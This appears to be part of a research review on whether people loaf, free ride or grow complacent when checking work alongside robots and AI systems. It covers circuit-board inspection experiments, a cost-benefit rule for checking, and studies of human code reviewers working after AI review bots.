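The robot's presence affected performance on simple and complex tasks much as a person's did, which is evidence in the other direction. Psychologists call this effect social facilitation, and one explanation is that people worry about being judged. But a robot can also be distracting, which could change performance even if nobody feels judged by it.

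An AI teammate's log of people's work may affect their effort more than the AI itself does. Microphones ended loafing in the shouting experiments, even though a microphone can't evaluate anyone. An AI's log could have the same effect if people expect someone to read it.

### Can people be loyal to a computer, or resent one?

A machine has no feelings to hurt and gains nothing from a good result, so people working with one should have one less reason to try hard. But they should also have no reason to hold back for fear of being exploited. If the robot does badly and the inspector cares about the boards, the collective effort model predicts that she will work harder to make up for it.

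The theory that computers are social actors suggests that people may not be so detached. It holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Schechtman et al. describe how its supporters tested it by taking a well-established finding from social psychology, replacing one of the people with a computer and rerunning the experiment.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) used this method with 56 students, who ranked 12 items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, exchanged information about the items with a computer, and then ranked them again. The researchers told half the students that they and the "blue computer" were the "blue team", and the other half that they were working as individuals. They also told half of each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only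 their own work would count.

The team name made no detectable difference. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer saw it more as a teammate, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. This fits the collective effort model, since a shared evaluation, unlike a team name, links the student's outcome to the computer's performance. But it is weak evidence about effort, because adopting the computer's ranking may take less thought than defending one's own. The experiment also had no human partners, so it cannot show whether students felt as attached to the computer as they would have to a person.

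Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, came closer to measuring loyalty through work. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they worked longer and better. Fogg and Nass also found evidence of retaliation, so people may hold back from a machine that has served them badly, even though the machine, unlike the partner in the sucker effect, cannot profit from their work.

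These experiments are old, and a related finding has failed to replicate. In a 1994 study, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they answered on that computer than on another one (5.6 against 4.5), as if they were being polite to it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the study with 132 people instead of 20 and found no difference (5.7 in both cases). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Another possible explanation is that people now assume computers share information, so participants may have been polite to both computers.

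Studies of newer machines have had mixed results. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that people may still treat chatbots as social actors, because chatbots are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), 492 people had text conversations designed to build closeness. They felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, probably because they were less motivated to engage, but they still felt some closeness.

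A weaker bond with machines could explain why the software exercise partners had less than half the effect of the human one. However, Feltz and colleagues found no significant difference between students with human and software partners in how strongly they felt part of a team or identified with it. Either a weaker bond was not the reason, or the questionnaires did not capture it.

Whatever she thinks of the robot, an inspector may also be loyal to her human colleagues or to the customers who will use the boards, or she may resent the managers who installed it. The model would treat either feeling as a change in how much she values the result. The machine could also affect these human relationships. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) report in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* that AI affected social cohesion among human teammates, and that its influence did not depend on people trusting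 it.

### Feeling less in control

People may also work less hard if they feel that the outcome depends less on them. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) studied this with a game in which 30 people had to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it burst. In some rounds, a small robot called Cozmo could stop the balloon instead, in which case the player lost no points.

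When people stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the number of points lost at 6.23 out of 8 if Cozmo could also have acted, and at 6.50 if they were playing alone. A second experiment replaced the robot with a faulty air pump, which sometimes broke down before the balloon burst and so saved the player's points, as Cozmo had. Control ratings hardly differed between the faulty pump (5.72) and a working one (5.82). In a third experiment, a robot partner and a human partner reduced people's sense of control by similar amounts.

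Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they see the other party as acting intentionally. That would count against the idea that a robot is just another tool. But they tested the robot and the pump with different people and did not directly compare the two effects. People's sense of control dropped by 0.27 points with the robot, Cozmo, and by 0.10 with the pump. With 30 people in each experiment, that difference could be due to chance.

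*The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* (Burke, 2024) also casts doubt on the role of intention. Across three online experiments, Burke described the partner as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. People felt less in control with a partner than alone, whichever description they read. They may have treated even a preprogrammed computer as an intentional partner, or people may feel less in control whenever something else might determine the outcome.

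It is unclear whether people who feel less in control also do less. In the third balloon experiment, people stopped about 56% of the balloons themselves when playing with a human and 48% when playing with the robot. The paper also reports these percentages in reverse, but only this order fits its other counts. People may have been more willing to free ride on the robot. However, the human partner was an accomplice who acted on a signal through headphones. If he reacted more slowly than the robot, players would have had more time to act first. Ciardo and colleagues think the robot was slower, but they do not report the delays.

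The game with Bobby has a similar problem. Le and colleagues found that when Bobby could also act, players in the second experiment stopped the circle on 65.6% of trials, down from 82.5% when alone, and their ratings of control fell from 71.6 to 62.0 out of 100. But the researchers had programmed Bobby to stop up to 30% of the circles if the player had not yet done so, so people could have acted less often while trying just as hard. How often a person acted did not predict how much control they felt.

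### Feeling more responsible

People may feel less in control with a machine than alone, yet they may accept more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found this difference in responsibility in four studies with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a harmful mistake, but were not told which member had caused it. They then used sliders to divide responsibility between a human employee and a teammate, who was either an AI system or another human employee.

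In some studies, participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The mistakes ranged from discrimination to wrong file numbers that made another team work overtime.

| Study and situation | Human's responsibility with an AI | Human's responsibility with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1: own team, discrimination | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2: someone else's team, falsified records | 64.59 | 51.42 |
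| 2: someone else's team, filing error | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3: own team, irresponsible lending | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4: own team, discrimination | 55.64 | 45.30 |
| 4: someone else's team, discrimination | 64.10 | 55.08 |

The difference is in the same direction in every comparison, which makes the finding fairly convincing even though the researchers did not preregister the studies. The first study found the smallest difference, and its participants' responses also varied more when the teammate was an AI (a standard deviation of 33.18, against 23.56 with a human).

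The researchers think that people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In a statistical model of the second study's data, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.33 points of the average 12.15-point difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy on similar sliders just after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The third study found no sign that people accepted more responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth. In the fourth, people thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the difference in responsibility.

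The scores do not show that people would feel more responsible while working. Because the sliders divided responsibility between two parties, the human's share would rise if people thought an AI cannot be responsible for anything. Participants also knew that something had gone wrong, whereas an inspector must decide how carefully to search before knowing whether the robot has missed anything.

Even someone who feels responsible may not try harder if she expects the search to be pointless. Suppose the fear of blame doubles the value the inspector places on a clean board, from 100 to 200. Beside the robot that would catch 95% of the defects she finds, her motivation in the model rises from 3.6 to 7.2, still only a tenth of what it was when she worked alone.

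In the circuit-board experiment, the students who followed the robot felt responsible but still overlooked more of the unmarked defects, which suggests a similar gap between feeling and performance. The loan studies cannot show whether responsibility raises effort, because their participants had no work to do.

### The missing experiment

The best test would give people the same task and the same partner's output, and change only the description of the partner. For example, people could inspect circuit boards with identical red marks. The researchers would tell one group that a colleague had made the marks, another that an AI teammate had, and a third that a plain software tool had. A fourth group would inspect unmarked boards alone, so that the researchers could tell whether anyone in the other groups was loafing.

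How a machine is described can affect how people respond to it. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* describes an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues in which people shared a reaction-time task with a robot. Participants showed signs of taking the robot's actions into account when they believed it worked in a human-like way, but not when they believed a separate computer was triggering its movements. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, likewise found that people's sense of acting jointly with a robot depended on whether they saw it as intentional. Neither result shows that people would work harder with a robot they saw in these ways.

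The plank experiment comes closest to the missing test because it measured effort. Its human and nearly human partners came from the same recording, so they differed mainly in their description and the cartoon effect. However, the experiment had no plain tool for comparison, and its scoring rule made the weaker person essential rather than redundant.

In the new experiment, the marks would have to miss the same defects in all three groups that see them, and miss enough for the researchers to measure how many of those defects each person finds. The researchers should recruit everyone through the same advertisement, assign them to groups at random, and pay the same individual bonus in every group. They should also tell the three groups how often the marks miss a defect, let them practise on the same boards, and ask how accurate they expect the marks to be. Otherwise, people might search less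 after the AI only because they expect it to be more accurate than the colleague.

If the three groups with marks all found equally few of the unmarked defects, and fewer than people working alone, that would suggest that redundancy or distraction by the marks matters more than feelings about the partner. If people searched harder after the colleague than after either machine, loyalty or a wish to make a good impression would be a likely reason. If the AI teammate had the same effect as the colleague but the tool did not, that would be good evidence that people treat an AI as a social partner.

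The experimenters could also test how much evaluation matters by telling half of each group that a supervisor would see their individual results. If the difference in effort between the colleague and the machines disappeared in that half, people had probably been working harder for the colleague because they felt judged.

The experiment would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the partner's description on effort, if that effect were half the size of the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis.

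## When is checking less the rational choice?

Checking less after a machine can be rational because searching takes time and attention. If a robot has already found nearly every defect, another search may not be worth the effort. Under plausible assumptions about the value of time and of finding a defect, the people who inspected circuit boards after the robot could have skipped most of their searches. But they spent as long as people working alone and found fewer of the remaining defects, which is hard to explain as a sensible way to save time.

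### What another search is worth

Suppose an inspector is deciding whether to search a board for errors. Let *r* be the residual error rate, the share of boards that still contain an error after the first checker has finished. Let *d* be the chance that she finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of searching.

If she skips the search, the expected loss is *r* × *L*. If she searches, she pays *c* and still misses some errors, so the expected loss is *c* + *r* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Searching is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

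*r* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is what the search is worth, and checking less is rational reliance when that is below the cost.

In the circuit-board experiment, 320 images contained 96 defects. A few images had two, but if we count each defect separately, *r* is 96/320, or 0.30, for someone working alone. The robot left five defects unmarked, which lowers *r* to 5/320, or 0.016. People working alone found about 80% of the defects, so *d* is 0.8. Cymek and colleagues did not estimate the cost of a search or an escaped defect, so suppose these are 1 and 10.

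| | Working alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Defects left per board | 0.30 | 0.016 |
| Value of searching one board | 2.4 | 0.125 |
| Value of searching all 320 boards | 768 | 40 |
| Cost of searching all 320 boards | 320 | 320 |

Searching is worthwhile when she works alone but not after the robot. This result depends heavily on *L*, the loss from an escaped defect. Searching after the robot would break even if *L* were 80, and the loss could easily be higher if the boards were for pacemakers.

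The rule treats a search as all or nothing, but an inspector can also take a quick look. Suppose a full search takes 11 seconds and finds 80% of the defects, with each second finding the same share (about 14%) of those that remain. Each second finds fewer than the last, so she should stop when the next one would cost more than it is likely to save. She should search for about 11 seconds if there are 0.30 defects per board, about three seconds if there are 0.10, and not at all if there are fewer than about 0.06. A sensible inspector would therefore gradually shorten her searches as the robot improved.

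### Reliance, free riding and complacency

An inspector can skip a search because it isn't worth doing, because she would bear only part of the loss, or because she overestimates the robot. She looks equally idle in all three cases, but her decision is best for everyone only in the first.

Suppose a much worse robot marks only a third of the defects, which leaves 0.20 per board. A search is now worth 0.20 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 to the factory, so she should do it. If she bears only half the loss from an escaped defect, however, the search is worth 0.8 to her and costs her 1. She would have searched when working alone, because half of 2.4 is more than 1, but now she is better off leaving the defects to the robot, even though it misses most of them. This free riding is rational for her but bad for the factory.

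Now suppose she bears the whole loss but believes the robot leaves only 0.05 defects per board. She thinks the search is worth 0.4 and skips it, a mistake called complacency that leaves her worse off.

| | Actual *r* | *r* she believes | Share of loss she bears | Value of search to everyone | Value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational reliance | 0.016 | 0.016 | All | 0.125 | 0.125 |
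| Free riding | 0.20 | 0.20 | Half | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Complacency | 0.20 | 0.05 | All | 1.6 | 0.4 |

She could also be complacent because she underestimates the harm a defect would do. But *r* is the easiest quantity to get wrong, because people don't see a machine's misses unless they look for them.

Complacency and free riding also need different remedies. Telling the inspector the robot's true miss rate would correct complacency but not free riding. Making her answer for the defects she lets through would correct free riding, but would do little if she believes there are hardly any to find. If she already relies on the robot as much as she should, either measure might only waste her time.

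People can also err in the other direction. The recruiters who sometimes overrode a nearly perfect AI apparently overestimated how much their own judgement added.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should not infer complacency from missed failures, as they often have, because someone who monitors a system exactly as much as she should will still miss some. Complacency means checking less often than is optimal, so researchers have to work out the optimal rate before they can call someone complacent.

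Suppose a fault in an automated pump shows on a gauge for one minute. The operator has other work, and the best balance between that work and catching faults is to check the gauge every five minutes. She will miss about four faults out of five without being complacent. An operator who catches every fault may be checking too often and neglecting her other work.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. But checking the automated task also takes time away from the other tasks, so people who check less when they are busy may be setting sensible priorities.

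The optimum is hard to work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do so for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The researchers assigned penalties to the ways people could divide their attention and found that the best way to monitor didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. Under the checking rule, by contrast, people should check less as a machine improves, if nothing else changes. Whether a researcher judges people complacent can therefore depend on which model of the optimum the researcher uses.

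Inspectors also need to keep checking to discover whether the robot has got worse, which the rule leaves out. The circuit-board robot did get worse in the last 80 images, where it missed five defects. With the same invented costs, searching was still worth only 0.5 per board in that final block, but it would have been worth 2.5 if an escaped defect had cost 50. Searching an occasional board thoroughly would take little effort and keep the estimate of *r* up to date.

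### A standard for a complete check

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people's checks with a fixed standard. The final analysis included 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could click to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded the share each person looked at, from 0 for no check to 1 for a complete one.

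On average, people looked at 60% of the relevant readings. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly but got the last one wrong, and 74% of people followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had looked at 49% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who caught the error had looked at 89%.

The score measures how much participants checked, but not whether they checked enough. A complete check is the right standard only if its benefit justifies the time and effort. The aid gave 12 diagnoses in the main session, and one was wrong. At that rate, a complete check that always exposed a false diagnosis would be worthwhile only if following a false diagnosis were more than 12 times as bad as doing the check. Participants also had two other tasks, and the researchers did not assign a value to errors or time. Some participants with low scores may have been complacent,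 while others may have judged the odds well.

The same experiment provides better evidence of complacency about the alarm. The researchers warned all the participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, half of them saw it miss two faults out of ten, while the others saw it catch all ten. In the main session it missed two out of 14, so those who had seen it fail had a much more accurate idea of its failure rate. They looked up more readings than the others when no alarm was showing (19 a minute, against 14), and only 18% of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 80% of the others.

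By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared (18% against 22%). People who had checked too little caught up once they saw the aid fail, which suggests that they had underestimated the risk, not that they were unwilling to work. Their earlier trust was reasonable after ten successes out of ten.

People also seem to estimate *r* separately for each thing a machine does. Seeing the aid miss faults did not make participants verify its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, described by Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen false diagnoses in training verified later ones more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Separate estimates are sensible if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but risky if they have a common cause, such as a broken sensor.

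### Do people respond to costs and stakes?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the costs and benefits of checking an AI. Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, so *r* was about 0.2. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

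When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking is easy. Some people also saw the AI's supposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hardest to solve unaided. It made no difference in small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones.

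Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same route but took more work to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it went through a wall, people accepted none of the wrong answers, although only 15 people saw this version.

These results fit the rule, but they don't isolate the effect of checking effort. A highlighted route makes a check quicker and a mistake easier to see, so it both lowers *c* and raises *d*. The red marks on the circuit boards probably reduced the effort of checking only at the marked spots.

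In another of the studies, all 114 participants solved some mazes for a bonus of 1 cent each and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher bonus. If a check always revealed the right exit, it would have earned an average of 0.2 cents at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher one. At the study's standard rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts pay for about half a second and 30 seconds of work. Anyone who spent several seconds checking a 1-cent maze was therefore working for something besides the bonus, such as the satisfaction of solving it.

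Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. The direction of the changes in the experiments supports this. But people can check more when checking takes little effort or pays well and still check too little in both cases, so the results do not show that anyone chose the right amount.

### What does relying on an AI cost?

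Researchers often call reliance appropriate if people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. That standard judges people in hindsight. Someone who follows an AI that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but that doesn't make following it a bad policy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a different measure. They define reliance as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

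Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Always following the AI gets 70 right. For simplicity, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, and so follows the AI 70 times and gets all 100 right. The person follows the AI 80 times, ten more than the ideal, and gets 70 right.

If she had still followed the AI 80 times but chosen the best occasions, she would have scored 90. Ten of the 30 lost points therefore come from relying on the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 20 come from following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. She would gain more from learning to recognise the AI's mistakes than from trusting it less overall.

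Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis may exaggerate that loss, because it compared people with an ideal decision-maker that effectively knew the answers in advance. But the researchers report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

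In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. In every version of the experiment, always following the AI would have worked better than what people did. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's own opinions. Checking the AI helped little because people could seldom tell when it was wrong, so *d* in the rule was low.

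This measure is useful for judging decisions, but it can't show whether people check too little. Its ideal decision-maker studies every case without spending any time or effort, so someone who sensibly skips a laborious check will appear to have made a loss. The measure also requires people's own answers before they see the AI's, so it would miss loafing by anyone who put little thought into those answers.

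### Rare errors are easy to miss

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It can affect people working alone, and Cymek notes that it is a concern in breast screening, where only 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. It may help explain why people working alone in Cymek's mammography experiments missed most of the targets. But the experiments had no version with more common targets, and participants were under mild time pressure, so rarity may be only part of the reason.

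A reliable first checker makes unmarked errors rare, so the low-prevalence effect can look just like loafing. In the circuit-board experiment, people working alone came across a defect on about one image in four. People who followed the robot saw 240 images before the first unmarked defect appeared. They might have missed some of the five unmarked defects at the end even when working alone if defects were that rare.

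An inspector who rarely finds anything may search more briefly, which is rational under the rule when *r* is low. She may also need stronger evidence before she marks a defect, which can also be rational. Suppose a faint line is visible on 90% of cracked boards and 5% of sound ones. If 30% of boards are cracked, a board with a faint line has an 89% chance of being cracked. If only 1.6% are cracked, the chance is 23%. An inspector could therefore search just as carefully as before, see the line, and reasonably decide that it is probably dust.

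If this happened in the circuit-board experiment, people who followed the robot should also have marked fewer sound spots by mistake. Cymek and colleagues did not report these false alarms, but in the mammography experiment, second inspectors who saw a partner's marks did make fewer false alarms than people working alone. They had also gone 240 images without an unmarked target, but they were not clearly worse at finding the targets that followed, so rarity doesn't always make people miss more. However, targets were already quite rare for the people working alone in that experiment, so the difference in rarity between the groups was smaller than with the circuit boards.

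A control group could work alone on the same 320 images, with the 91 defects that the robot marked repaired and only the five it missed left in. If they found about 3.3 of the five, as people did when they checked after the robot, the rarity of defects would be enough to explain the result. If they found about 4.2, as people did when they worked alone on the original boards, the cause would have to be the robot or its marks.

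### Telling loafing from good judgement

Under the checking rule, an inspector's decision depends on *r*, *d*, *L* and *c*, not on whether her partner is a person or a robot or whether anyone will know what she found. To separate social loafing from good judgement, researchers should therefore hold *r*, *c* and *L* fixed and vary only who the partner is or whether the person's contribution can be identified. If effort changes, the rule cannot explain it.

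When researchers make contributions identifiable, the harm from an escaped defect stays the same, but the inspector bears more of it. If she then searches more, and her beliefs about her partner's accuracy haven't changed, she was probably free riding before.

Cymek's 2018 experiments on monitoring automation came close to this test. The automation and the partner were the same whether or not people expected feedback on their own monitoring, so a low *r* cannot explain why only those who expected no feedback monitored less. This is good evidence of loafing alongside a human partner.

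The two mammography experiments allow a rougher comparison. The first inspectors searched the same images in both, but their partners could see their marks only in the nonblinded experiment. In both experiments, they found an average of about 0.9 more targets per block than people working alone, so letting a partner see their marks made no apparent difference to how many targets they found. But the groups were small and the participants differed between experiments, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

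The circuit-board experiment was not a test of this kind, because the robot changed *r* as well as giving people a partner. Its search times are still relevant, because the reason to check less is to save time and effort. People worked at their own pace and searched for about 75 minutes, so anyone who decided that the robot was good enough could have saved a lot of time, but those who searched after the robot saved no time on average.

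### Is attention a cost too?

One objection is that checking takes mental effort as well as time. The people who followed the robot may have saved that effort while moving their hands at the usual speed. If so, relying on the robot may have been rational.

People want to avoid mental effort, and researchers can estimate how much money avoiding it is worth to them. In their last maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money an explanation was worth to 76 people. Participants valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow, as one would expect if they were paying to avoid mental effort.

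With the invented figures from the circuit-board example, even a small saving in effort would justify easing off. People who worked alone found 0.93 more of the five defects than people who followed the robot. At 10 per defect, that is worth 9.3 over the whole session, or about 0.03 per board. Full attention was not worthwhile if the effort it took was valued at more than that.

But by the same calculation, the whole search was worth only 0.125 per board. An inspector who weighed effort against benefit in this way should have cut her search time too, unless she thought her time had no other use. The students may have thought so, since they had signed up for a long session in return for course credit and some may have assumed they could not leave early. In that case, it would have been reasonable for them to save attention but not time. A factory inspector paid by the hour may be in the same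 position.

The objection therefore shows that reliance could be rational, but not that anyone chose to be less attentive. Of the people who followed the false diagnosis on the simulated spacecraft, about 20% had looked at every reading that would have shown it was wrong. They would have scored 1 for that check, which indicates no complacency. They had already made the effort to call up the readings, as had the people in the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues who didn't take in what they called up, so it would be odd for either group to ignore the information on purpose.

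Researchers can call almost any lapse in checking rational if they count mental effort they haven't measured, because they can always assume that the effort outweighed the benefit of checking. The explanation therefore has to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Paying people a bonus for every unmarked defect they find could help show why they had been missing defects. If they had chosen to save attention, a large enough bonus should make them find more defects without raising more false alarms. If they had been noticing faint cracks and dismissing them as dust, they should find more defects but also raise more false alarms. If their attention had drifted after hundreds of boards with nothing to find, even a large bonus might do little.

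## Do human reviewers look less closely when an AI reviewer also comments?

Like the circuit-board inspector, a developer who opens a pull request after an AI reviewer has commented can see what the AI flagged before starting to look. In a 2024 experiment, developers who started from an AI's review reported more minor problems than developers without one, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. The number of human comments has not consistently dropped in teams that adopted review bots. In a 2026 survey, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that they had reviewed too little after relying on AI. But none of these studies measured how closely people read the code, so it is still uncertain whether an AI reviewer makes them less careful.

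### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The developers had been programming for 11 years on average, and all but one were working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems across 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. They recorded over 50 hours of work and analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

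In the first condition, developers had no automated review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments and add their own.

| Average per review, unless stated | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
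|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the automated review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, problems the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the developer's final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually all |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

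Reviews that started from a GPT-4 review were longer, but many of the extra problems they listed were minor. Two outside developers rated each problem from 1 (fixing it is optional) to 3 (the code can't be accepted without a fix). The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found without help averaged 1.8, and the additional problems from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

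Developers may have looked less carefully for the planted problems when they started from GPT-4's reviews. Those reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, yet developers who started from them ended up with 50%, the same as developers who started without a review. If they had also found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%.

But the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder than the rest. In the extreme case, GPT-4 found only problems the developers would have found anyway, and even a perfectly careful developer would have reached only 50%. That extreme is unlikely, because people and language models tend to notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and suggested only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had. It also raised many issues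 they hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

Some loss of care is therefore plausible, but the experiment can't show how large it was. The direct test would compare how often developers with and without GPT-4's review found the problems that GPT-4 missed, as Cymek and colleagues did with the defects their robot missed. Tufano and colleagues don't report this comparison, though they have published their data. The experiment was also small. If developers working alone find half of the planted problems, the results are consistent with developers who start from GPT-4's review finding anywhere from a third to two-thirds of them.

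The review times are not evidence of loafing either. Developers with an automated review took longer on average, partly because they had to read its comments and check them against the code. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors.

### Did the flagged lines hold their attention?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the automated review had pointed out. Their main evidence is that developers with an automated review, as a group, commented on fewer distinct lines. Part of that difference came from the experiment's design, because everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help started from the same review, and those who kept its comments were bound to comment on the same lines. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions. A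 developer can also read a line closely and have nothing to say about it.

Comments could plausibly steer reviewers' attention, since much weaker cues do. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, described by Tufano and colleagues, 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first, even though nobody else was reviewing the code. Steering can also help reviewers. In a similar experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 people, seeing another reviewer's comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. A reviewer whose attention is drawn to the flagged lines may therefore miss a bug elsewhere without making less effort.

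GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models, so the complete review is probably a better guide to the effect of a good AI reviewer. Developers who had it kept essentially everything in it, but they also reported 5.6 further problems each and took no less time than people without it. That is reassuring, but they used it for only one program and had no chance to learn how good it was. The second checkers who reduced their effort in Cymek and Manzey's experiment had repeatedly seen a reliable partner's findings, as a developer would after months with a good AI reviewer.

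Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested a related question in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the suggestions took more than 5% longer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well AI reviewers detect bugs, still cites the 2024 experiment for controlled evidence of how AI reviews affect developers.

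### Teams that adopted review bots

Most other evidence comes from comparing a team's records before and after it adopted a bot. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance company, which introduced a GPT-4 reviewer in late 2023. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after Beko adopted the bot. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments on each of those 1,568.

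| | Human comments per pull request, before → after | Average time to close, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min |

The overall drop in human comments was not statistically significant, but two projects had significant changes in opposite directions. People commented twice as often as before in Project 1 but about a fifth as often in Project 2, where they also closed pull requests in half the time. The changes in Project 2 would be expected if reviewers had begun to leave the work to the bot. One employee worried about this and thought reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

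The trend in Project 2 could also have a cause other than less careful review. Authors could fix what the bot found before a colleague opened the pull request, which would leave the colleague less to comment on. Authors at Beko added 88 sets of changes after the bot commented and before any person did, so this happened at least sometimes. The study also had no comparison group of projects without the bot, so other changes in the teams may have caused either trend.

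Earlier bots followed fixed rules. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that had adopted bots that report how much of a project's code its automatic tests cover. They compared the year before adoption with the year after. Projects accepted more pull requests (proposed code changes) each month after adoption, and the researchers report that people discussed the accepted ones less.

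But the change in discussion was tiny. On the study's logarithmic scale, comments rose by 0.023 when the bot arrived, then fell by 0.002 a month relative to the earlier trend, so the decline took about a year to cancel the initial rise. Developers told the researchers that the reports gave them more confidence in a change and let contributors improve it without a discussion. A coverage report doesn't search for bugs, so it would give reviewers little reason to search less themselves.

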